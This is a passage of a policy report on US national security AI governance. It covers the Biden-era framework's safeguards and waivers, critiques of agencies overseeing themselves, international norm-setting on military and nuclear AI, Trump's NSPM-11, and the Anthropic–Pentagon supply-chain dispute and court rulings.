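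The assessment also had to cover the model's data, including their source and whether they reflected the conditions in which the model would be used. If the company selling the model refused to share its training data, the agency had to get an adequate description of them. Examining the data could expose a serious weakness. Because known spies are rare, the company might have trained the model on records from banks, where downloading files at 3 a.m. is more suspicious than at an agency whose analysts work nights during a crisis.

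Next, the agency had to test the model in a realistic setting. It might run the model on its own network for six months without acting on the scores, then compare them with what investigators already knew. "To the extent practicable", someone not directly involved in developing the model also had to evaluate it and give the results to the agency's AI governance board. This reviewer could be another official of the same agency.

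The agency had to look for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias, partly by checking whether the model was much less accurate for some groups than for others. For example, a model trained on past investigations that focused on staff with relatives abroad might flag such staff too often. The agency had to "identify and mitigate" the causes, but it did not have to remove the bias completely.

Finally, the agency had to train the security officers who would use the scores on how the model worked and how it was likely to go wrong. It also had to reduce the risk that they would trust the model too much, since an officer who has just seen a score of 95 may find an ordinary holiday suspicious. The framework let the agency choose how to do this. It could, for example, hide the score until an officer had read the file.

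### Once the model was running

The agency had to make particular people accountable for decisions based on the model and create a process for referring difficult cases to senior leaders. It also had to keep testing the model and periodically review whether its risks and benefits had changed. For instance, if the agency moved everyone to a new filing system, the model might wrongly flag the resulting downloads as theft.

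The agency was also to consult employees and their representatives about the model, tell employees about it and get their consent, but only "as appropriate". The agency would probably argue that asking a suspected spy for consent was not appropriate, because it would defeat the purpose of using the model.

If the agency then took away an analyst's access to secrets, partly because of her score, it had to tell her that AI had informed the decision, as far as law and policy allowed. Without that notice, she might not know there was a score to dispute. If she disputed the decision, the agency had to have a person consider her case promptly and offer a possible remedy, "where practicable". But the framework gave her no right to see the score or the records behind it.

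These extra protections did not cover the general public. If an agency used a similar model to put a traveller on a watch list, the framework did not require the agency to notify him or give him a way to appeal.

### Waivers

An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system. The officer had to assess the risks of that system in its intended setting and explain in writing why following the practice would do one of three things:

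- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical agency operations;
- cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

The first ground could apply if checking the insider-threat model for bias required collecting sensitive information about employees' religion. The second was the easiest to stretch. An agency looking for a leaker could argue that six months of testing would interfere with a critical operation. The third set a high standard, since the government uses the same phrase to define top secret information.

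A waiver lasted up to a year, and the framework did not limit how many times the officer could renew it. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to consult the agency's privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials, but did not need their agreement.

The officer had to tell the agency's leaders immediately after granting or revoking a waiver, and send the details to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The officer also had to keep a central record of waivers, reassess any waiver if circumstances changed significantly, and review all waivers every year. These rules would have made it hard to hide a waiver from the agency's leaders or the White House. But nobody outside the agency had to approve a waiver, and the framework gave the adviser no express power to overturn one.

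It was unclear whether the officer could also waive the extra protections for employees, which the framework listed separately from the minimum practices. An agency might not have needed a waiver, because phrases such as "as appropriate" already gave it a lot of discretion.

### Who checked, and what the public could see

Every covered agency had to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board by 23 December 2024. The officer was responsible both for removing barriers to AI and for making sure the agency followed the rules. In the invented case, one person could promote the insider-threat model, evaluate it (if they had not helped develop it), chair the board that received the evaluation, and waive the remaining tests.

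The other officials on the board provided some counterweight. They had to include people responsible for privacy and civil liberties, law, cybersecurity, budgets and the work that the AI would support. Each agency also needed oversight officials who reported directly to its head or principal deputy. The framework suggested that these officials investigate misuse and make sure the agency could handle complaints, including anonymous ones.

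Agencies had to update their whistleblower procedures so that anyone using AI for military or intelligence purposes could report harm to privacy, civil liberties or safety. For example, a security officer could report colleagues who used an AI model to look for staff who had criticised the agency's director. Reports went to "relevant oversight officials", and the framework created no new body outside the agencies to receive them.

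The public was entitled to see very little of this work.

| Record | Who had to receive it | What agencies had to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation of a system | The agency's AI governance board | Nothing |
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses | National security adviser | Nothing |
| Details of each waiver | Agency leaders, department head and national security adviser | Whatever the privacy officers' yearly reports could safely include |
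| Number of waivers | The public | Yearly totals, and how many were still active |
| Yearly report on AI oversight | Agency head, at least | As much as secrecy rules allowed |
| Departments' own AI rules | National security adviser, before issue | As much as was "feasible and appropriate" |

The waiver totals were the firmest commitment to openness, but they could not show which safeguards an agency dropped or whom that affected. The privacy officers' reports could have been more useful than the totals. A 2007 law already required these reports, and they go to congressional committees and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as well as agency heads.

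Civilian agencies disclosed much more. In December 2024 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released an inventory of 158 active AI applications, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. The government has kept the civilian reporting system under Trump. With limited exceptions, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to make a yearly inventory and report on their waivers.

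### Whether agencies could police themselves

Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected most strongly to the lack of independent oversight. In the Just Security collection of expert reactions, he wrote that the new rules allowed agencies "to continue policing themselves", and called this a recipe for dangerous technologies to spread in secret. The ACLU, in a press release quoted by Liang, complained of "few substantive safeguards on a wide range of AI-driven activities". According to Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, also thought the rules relied too much on agencies policing themselves.

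Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center cited DHS's record as a reason to distrust internal oversight. The department has had a civil rights office and a privacy office, but she wrote that weak powers and little support from leaders had kept them from stopping abuses, including racial and religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She wanted agencies to assign some of their new AI specialists to oversight.

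Toomey and Patel had proposed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as a model for independent review, or even as the body to carry it out. The board would have been a weak check in practice. By September 2025 it lacked a quorum, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, wrote in the same collection that the executive branch was "not tying its hands", because agencies could waive the safeguards when national security seemed to demand it. She worried that agencies would be judging their own decisions if they also oversaw their waivers. The framework was stricter than her description of the memorandum suggests, because it required written reasons and put a time limit on each waiver, though not on renewals.

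Secrecy made these arrangements harder to judge. Patel expected the work to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors" and noted that privacy officers' yearly reports had often been "sanitized". In *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), EPIC objected that the framework gave few details about what public reports would contain.

Toomey's last complaint was that people harmed by AI would have "virtually no information and little recourse". He was right about the general public, though the framework gave federal employees some notice and a way to dispute decisions. But even employees could not sue to enforce its rules, because a footnote stated that it created no legal rights against the government. The analyst in the invented case might still sue under another law, such as one against discrimination, but courts are reluctant to second-guess decisions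 about access to secrets.

### What former officials said in its favour

Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, gave the Biden administration "significant credit for wrestling seriously" with the problem. She welcomed the memorandum's attention to legality, accountability and whistleblowers. But she warned of a "double black box", in which agencies use hard-to-understand algorithms in operations that outsiders cannot see. She thought agencies should have to justify their decisions to people not closely involved in the work.

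Deeks suggested that the new governance boards and the group of chief AI officers might partly meet that need, but she also wanted Congress and close allies to ask how agencies were carrying out the memorandum. She proposed an interagency review of high-impact operations, led by the National Security Council and similar to the one that reportedly exists for targeted killings. The framework included no such review, which would have let officials from elsewhere in government question our agency's claims about its insider-threat model. Reviewing every high-impact system this way would have been slow because so many qualified, but it might have worked for waivers or the most dangerous uses.

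Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, welcomed how easily officials could update the framework, though later officials could weaken it just as easily. Rosen, despite her criticisms, thought common rules were better than the "fragmented patchwork" they replaced. None of the three defended the lack of outside oversight.

The main practical argument for the safeguards was that clear rules would speed up the use of AI. "Uncertainty breeds caution," Sullivan said in his speech on the memorandum. With agreed rules, a lawyer unsure about the insider-threat model could tell the agency which tests to run instead of refusing to approve the model.

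The argument is plausible, and the intelligence agencies adopted it in their own rules, which describe reducing unintended bias as critical to faster adoption. But it is hard to test. The Pentagon gave more than a million people access to commercial chatbots while the framework was in force, so the safeguards did not prevent rapid adoption. This does not show that the safeguards helped, because much everyday chatbot use would not have been high-impact.

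### What agencies did

The heads of seven departments and the Director of National Intelligence had until 22 April 2025 to issue or update their rules in line with the framework, as did the heads of any other covered agencies that used AI in national security systems. The clearest public evidence that they did so is two directives issued in the last days of Biden's term.

Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, signed the Intelligence Community's AI directive on 17 January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a common system for managing AI risks that includes, at a minimum, the framework's restrictions and safeguards. Agencies must report waivers within three days to the chief AI officer for the whole Intelligence Community, who shares them with the director's civil liberties office. The directive also goes beyond the framework in several ways:

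- agencies must list every AI model in a central registry;
- they must audit their AI periodically;
- anyone who receives data substantially influenced by AI must be told so, unless secrecy prevents it;
- staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's recommendations when appropriate.

The directive is looser than the framework in one respect, because it lists issuing waivers among agency heads' duties, whereas the framework allowed only chief AI officers to grant them. Trump's officials later amended the directive to reflect his orders on diversity and gender, but kept its references to the memorandum and the framework.

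The DHS directive, also from January 2025, covered the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, according to CDO Magazine. It set rules for buying, testing and operating AI and for reporting incidents. FedScoop reported that it banned staff from relying on AI alone to take enforcement action or deny government benefits. It also banned the "unlawful or improper" use of predictions about people's future behaviour, a rule that could have restricted an insider-threat model.

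In early 2025, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had issued AI guidance and appointed a chief AI officer but needed to do more to ensure responsible use, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The audit covered the department's AI generally, not just its national security systems.

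The Pentagon started work before the deadline. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) says that officials were drafting guidance on the safeguards in both M-24-10 and the memorandum, and had built an initial internal list of AI uses. It reports no waivers, but that report concerned the civilian rules and came months before the framework's safeguards took effect. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the final guidance.

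The best public evidence of work on the framework under Trump comes from the CIA's privacy office. The office stated in CIA's *803 Report* (2026) that during 2025 it was consulted on efforts to bring the agency into line with the framework and OMB's newer civilian rules, and that it advised on the CIA's own AI policy. This shows that CIA officials still took the framework seriously, but not that they finished the work or tested any particular system.

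The CIA report should also have included the agency's waivers, because the framework required privacy officers to list them in these yearly reports. The report's section on AI mentions none, and the report has no classified annex. The CIA may have granted no waivers, or it may have left them out to protect secrets.

Public reporting was also slow. The director's civil liberties office did not publish its report on 2024 until November 2025. That report, ODNI's *Office of Civil Liberties, Privacy, and Transparency Annual Report* (2025), records that the office advised the new council of intelligence agencies' chief AI officers, but it covers a period before the safeguards took effect. On the same schedule, the report on 2025 would have come out after Trump rescinded the framework.

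Neither the Pentagon nor the Director of National Intelligence appears to have published a waiver total. The first annual totals had to be published before the June 2026 repeal, whether the year is counted from the framework's release or from the date its safeguards took effect. There is also no public confirmation that the national security adviser received any inventories. Agencies did not have to publish those, so the missing waiver totals are stronger evidence of noncompliance.

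In November 2026, an Intelligence Community web page, *SI Ethics*, still listed the framework. The page had changed "AI" in the framework's title to "SI", for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. Trump had rescinded the memorandum's "associated guidance" five months earlier, so it is unclear whether the agencies still considered themselves bound by the framework.

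## The attempt to set international norms

The framework's safeguards applied only to American agencies. In section 5 of the memorandum, Biden told the State Department to plan how to persuade other governments to accept similar rules. He cited as precedents America's role in limiting the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and in building the system by which governments, companies and engineers jointly run the internet.

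### What the State Department had to write

The department had until 21 February 2025 to write a strategy for promoting norms on AI, or shared expectations about how governments and companies should behave. The White House's published text required the strategy to cover relations with allies, dealings with competitors, and work in technical bodies, the United Nations and the G7, a group of seven large democracies with advanced economies. The strategy had to promote safe AI in general and responsible uses of AI in national security.

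The norms had to be as consistent as possible with American rules, including the 2023 order and M-24-10. They also had to fit international texts that the United States already supported. Biden named four such texts, none of them legally binding.

| Text | Who supported it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles, 2019 | Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and some other governments | AI should respect human rights and be transparent, secure and accountable |
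| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | The G7 | Developers of advanced AI should test it for risks, report its limits and keep it secure |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | All 193 member states, by consensus | Countries should promote safe AI and share its benefits |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | 56 states by December 2024 | Armed forces should use AI lawfully and under responsible human command |

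The Political Declaration is the only one of the four that is about war. The United States launched it in The Hague in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Neither China nor Russia joined. The declaration requires military AI to comply with international law, in particular the law of war. It also says states should weigh risks against benefits and minimise accidents and unintended bias, in a passage reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The framework ordered American agencies to follow the declaration.

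Gregory Allen of CSIS was impressed by how quickly the declaration had gained support. He said UN talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for ten years without producing a ban or a definition of the weapons. But the declaration was much easier to accept, because it banned nothing and governments could endorse it without changing their laws.

### Why rules at home were supposed to help abroad

The memorandum relied on the idea that a government is better placed to ask others to limit their military AI if it has already published its own rules. It can then show that it accepts the same limits and offer them a text to copy. Section 4.2 called for American rules that would help build "broad international support" for the American approach, and section 5 directed the State Department to promote the memorandum's norms and practices.

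Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, summed up the policy as "lead with substance" in his December 2024 interview with CSIS. His best example was the G7 code, much of which was based on voluntary safety commitments that American companies had first made to the White House. Buchanan also gave a commercial reason for common standards, saying that American companies did not want to deal with 193 different sets. In November 2024, ten countries with AI safety institutes or similar bodies met in San Francisco to start work on technical standards.

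The approach had two weaknesses. A government can't credibly ask others to follow stricter rules than its own, and the framework let agencies waive its safeguards and judge their own compliance. Another country could copy those arrangements and have just as little outside oversight. The approach also depended on other governments believing that the American rules would last, although a new president could revoke them.

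### The test case: nuclear weapons

American diplomats had the most success with the principle that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Kimball (2026) points out in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the Political Declaration originally included the same commitment, but that the final version left it out.

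On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that the United States had made the pledge and would welcome the same statement from China and Russia (GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*). American and Chinese officials met in Geneva later that month to discuss AI. CSIS thought they had probably raised the subject of the pledge, but neither government has confirmed it.

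China was still reluctant in September, when a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a document that called human control over nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The United States endorsed the document, but China did not, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

On 24 October 2024, the framework turned the American pledge into a prohibition for agencies. Twenty-three days later, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

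Jake Sullivan told reporters that the United States and China had never said this together before. When one reporter asked what had changed since China rejected the Seoul document, Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

The theory would predict these events, but they are weak evidence for it. The framework probably made little difference, because the American pledge was already two years old. Xi also gave up very little. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in this area, and he presented the statement as a starting point.

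The statement was also narrower than the American rule because it covered the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision. A president could fully control the decision and still order a strike because an AI warning system had mistaken a satellite launch for an attack.

By July 2026, India, Pakistan and all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had endorsed some version of human control. But the Arms Control Association found that they had not agreed on definitions and were not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

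### American diplomacy under Trump

The State Department does not appear to have published the strategy, though the memorandum did not require publication. The strategy was due 32 days into Trump's term. By then he had revoked the 2023 order, one of the American rules that the norms were supposed to match.

Ten days before the deadline, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's declaration.

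The change was clearest at the United Nations. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. In 2025 it voted against a similar one, joined only by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American forces, but the resolution only urged states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and scheduled a three-day exchange of views in 2026. Kimball later called the exchange inconclusive.

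The United States' *Explanation of vote* also said that the American armed forces had been the first to adopt a policy on autonomous weapons and ethical principles for AI. Biden's officials had cited such rules when asking other countries to adopt similar ones, but Trump's diplomats used them to argue that the United States was already the "gold standard". They offered to discuss the subject outside the UN.

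A second resolution, in December 2025, demanded human control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's. The United States voted no, but so did Britain and France, so the vote is weaker evidence about Trump's policy. The three countries objected that the text did not sufficiently recognise AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their 2022 pledge (France's *Explanation of vote* (2025)). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* suggests that the nuclear powers feared even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about their behaviour.

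Trump's officials kept the nuclear pledge itself. In May 2026 they told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases".

The UN General Assembly wanted to go further than the United States on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, reported that a 2025 resolution called on states to finish drafting the elements of an international agreement, with a view to later negotiations. The Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6, according to the UN record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The United States and its allies had long preferred voluntary guidelines such as the Political Declaration. Kimball wrote that even the effort to promote those guidelines stalled under Trump, as his administration tried to speed up the use of autonomous weapons.

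In February 2026 the United States also declined to endorse the outcome of a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain, after endorsing those of the two earlier summits. China declined too. Eighty-five states attended, but only 40 had endorsed the outcome by late that month, down from more than 60 after the Seoul summit, according to RSIS. The American refusal was only part of the reason for the drop. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) cites delegates who said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

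The same month, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a scientific panel on the effects of AI. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no. American allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's powers (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*).

Trump dropped the goal of building international norms when he replaced the memorandum with NSPM-11 in June 2026. In the text published by the White House, he still asked the State Department for a strategy, but one for working with allies against threats from foreign AI. He accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but did not tell American diplomats to seek any commitments from them.

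### The return to talks with China

Three months later, Trump made an agreement of this kind himself. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had said the leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

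The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described it in a television interview, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target, or only that somebody approves a plan written by a machine.

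### Whether a country can race and set norms

One criticism of American policy is that a country cannot lead on norms while declaring that it is in a race. A government determined to win has a reason to reject any limit that might slow it down. Klare made this connection when he linked the American votes at the UN to Trump's call for victory in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Other countries may also suspect that the limits such a government proposes are meant to hold them back.

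Biden's diplomats had more trouble with suspicion. In his speech on the memorandum, Sullivan said that the United States had to deploy AI for national security faster than its rivals and should be willing to discuss the technology with Beijing (Liang). At the Lima meeting, Xi complained about American controls on chip exports.

The usual reply is that rivals accept limits only from a strong competitor, because they have little to gain from bargaining with a weak one. Sullivan made a milder version of this argument after Lima, saying the nuclear statement showed that the two countries could manage risks together "even with competition". China's conduct supports him. It made that statement two years after Biden restricted its access to advanced chips, and it agreed to more talks in 2026 while Trump was openly seeking dominance.

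These agreements show that rivals can cooperate, but they do not show that American strength was the reason. Russia, India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious reason to credit the American lead in AI for that. A better test would be a limit that required China to give up something it wanted, such as a type of autonomous weapon it planned to build. Neither Biden nor Trump has announced such a limit.

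## From review to repeal, January 2025 to December 2026

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office, but the memorandum survived because Biden had signed it as a separate directive. The revocation affected only the order's instruction to prepare the memorandum, which officials had already carried out.

On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which posed more of a threat to the memorandum. He told three advisers, including his national security adviser, to review what the government had done under the 2023 order and identify anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate. The 2023 order had called for the memorandum, so it arguably fell within the review. But an agency head cannot rescind a president's directive, so the reviewers could only advise Trump to rescind it.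 Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise its civilian rules, M-24-10, but the order did not mention the memorandum.

Officials continued to treat the memorandum as binding. The intelligence agencies' AI directive still cited it, and the CIA was working to comply with its framework in 2025. The best evidence that the memorandum remained in force is Trump's decision to rescind it in June 2026, which would have been unnecessary if it had already lapsed.

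Trump does not appear to have explained why he waited. He may have seen little reason to hurry, because he shared Biden's aims of speeding up adoption, building data centres and protecting American models from theft. The parts he disliked did little to constrain him, since only the president could enforce them. Hegseth launched his "AI-first" strategy in January 2026 without asking for a repeal.

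### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum did not settle whether a company could limit how the armed forces used its model. This became a public dispute in early 2026.

American military and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were set only by contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

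In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft contract language for three months.

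Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. An agency might, for example, combine records it had lawfully bought into detailed profiles of millions of people. The company also said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

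The Pentagon wanted no supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He argued that a company creates "operational uncertainty" when it supplies critical AI but reserves control over lawful uses of it. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that the model will perform its task.

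The framework was still in force, but it did not ban either use that Anthropic refused. Anthropic was therefore asking the Pentagon to accept stricter limits than the government had set for itself.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

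The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The label allows the government to keep a company out of defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. But according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Anthropic argued that the two measures contradicted each other.

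### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two supply-chain laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had not given it a fair chance to respond, and had misused the first of the two laws. By then the government had backed away from its theory that Anthropic could access deployed models through a back door. It argued instead that it had lost trust in the company, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage. They had threatened to declare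 the company essential to national security days before calling it a risk, and were still discussing work with it on its new model, Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

MeriTalk reported that Lin also ruled against eight other agencies, including the State, Treasury and Energy departments, that had ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products. The government won on the same claim for five more agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

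On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

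The judges were partly assessing different dangers. A company with no access to a deployed model cannot sabotage it, which undercuts the back-door theory. But the company still trains the next version and could change how that version behaves before delivering it. Katsas thought the Pentagon could act on its fear of such a change. Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do such a thing, and noted that the government had conceded the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

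Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases.

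The Pentagon began moving from Anthropic to other suppliers without waiting for the courts to rule. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon does not have to buy from it again.

### NSPM-11 and the memorandum compared

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending. The table compares it with Biden's memorandum and framework.

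| Subject | Memorandum and framework, 2024 | NSPM-11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests before release; NSA and Energy Department run classified ones | Pentagon, NSA and intelligence director write standard tests for AI used in national security |
| Banned uses | Nine, some with conditions | No detailed list; no censorship, ideological bias, or unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
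| Who is accountable | Agency heads, with chief AI officers and governance boards | Commanders, directors and agency heads |
| Companies' power to disable systems | No rule in the public text | Agencies must make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without approval |
| Ending contracts | No rule in the public text | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law allows |
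| Allies and norms | Strategy to promote international norms; study of joint development | Strategy to work with allies against threats from foreign AI |
| Civil liberties | Specific safeguards for rights, with some extra protection for US persons | General duty to respect the Constitution and laws protecting "American citizens" |

The first row can mislead, because Biden's main tests and Trump's had different purposes. Biden wanted to know whether a company's new model could help an attacker anywhere in the world, while Trump was concerned in NSPM-11 with whether an agency could rely on the AI it used. Trump had covered testing before public release in Executive Order 14409, issued three days before NSPM-11, and CAISI kept its own agreements with developers. Still, Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Department, which Biden had given the main role in testing.

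Trump also required the systems themselves to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and NSPM-11 defines each term. A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape towards chosen objectives, and a controllable system is one they can monitor and correct. NSPM-11 defines AI security but not AI safety, although steerability and controllability partly overlap with safety.

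Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that this standard will mean little unless agencies can measure it (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a pair of commentaries for the Council on Foreign Relations). Trump ordered research on all four qualities and plans for a test range, but provided no new money for either.

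### Control over suppliers

The rules on companies are NSPM-11's largest addition. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, from the AI policy database AGORA, classifies Biden's memorandum as applying mainly to the government, not the private sector. NSPM-11 is also addressed to officials, but Trump used government contracts to change how suppliers behave.

Agencies must ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can switch off a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of Anthropic. Developers often replace their models, and a new version may handle a task worse than the old one, which soldiers should not discover during an operation.

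Agencies must also end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires it, for example to test a product or share intelligence on threats. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. An exception under NSPM-11 could let an agency keep working with a company that the Pentagon had excluded, whereas waivers under Biden's framework had released agencies from safeguards.

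Horowitz, a former Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, called the Anthropic dispute "the obvious subtext" of these provisions. It is unclear, however, whether Anthropic's two limits would have violated them. According to the California court, the company could not control Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it, so it had no ability to disable the system. A company might comply with the rule on disabling systems and still refuse, in its contract, to permit certain uses.

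The termination rule is vaguer. It covers conduct inconsistent with any part of the policy, and one part is making the best models "broadly available" to national security staff. An official could argue that a company which repeatedly refuses lawful uses is obstructing that aim, but Trump did not write this into the text. Nguyen separates the question of who controls a deployed system from the question of who decides which uses are acceptable. NSPM-11 settles the first in the government's favour but leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide acceptable uses.

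### The administration's reasons

The administration gave its reasons in NSPM-11 and in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It said earlier policy had slowed adoption with bureaucracy, burdened AI with "ideological mandates", and left agencies dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

The complaint about bureaucracy has some basis, since the framework's safeguards took work to implement. But commercial chatbots spread quickly through the Pentagon while those safeguards applied, so any delay probably affected more sensitive uses, and little is public about those.

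The fact sheet does not identify the ideological mandates. They are most likely the requirements to look for discrimination and harmful bias. Trump did not object to every rule about bias, since he prohibited agencies from embedding "ideological bias" in AI.

His complaint about single suppliers is harder to connect to the memorandum. Depending on one company is dangerous, as the Pentagon discovered when it had to move its classified work off Claude, but the memorandum's public text contained no instruction to rely on Anthropic. Biden had told agencies to simplify purchasing so that less experienced companies could compete, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four developers.

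### What happened to the framework

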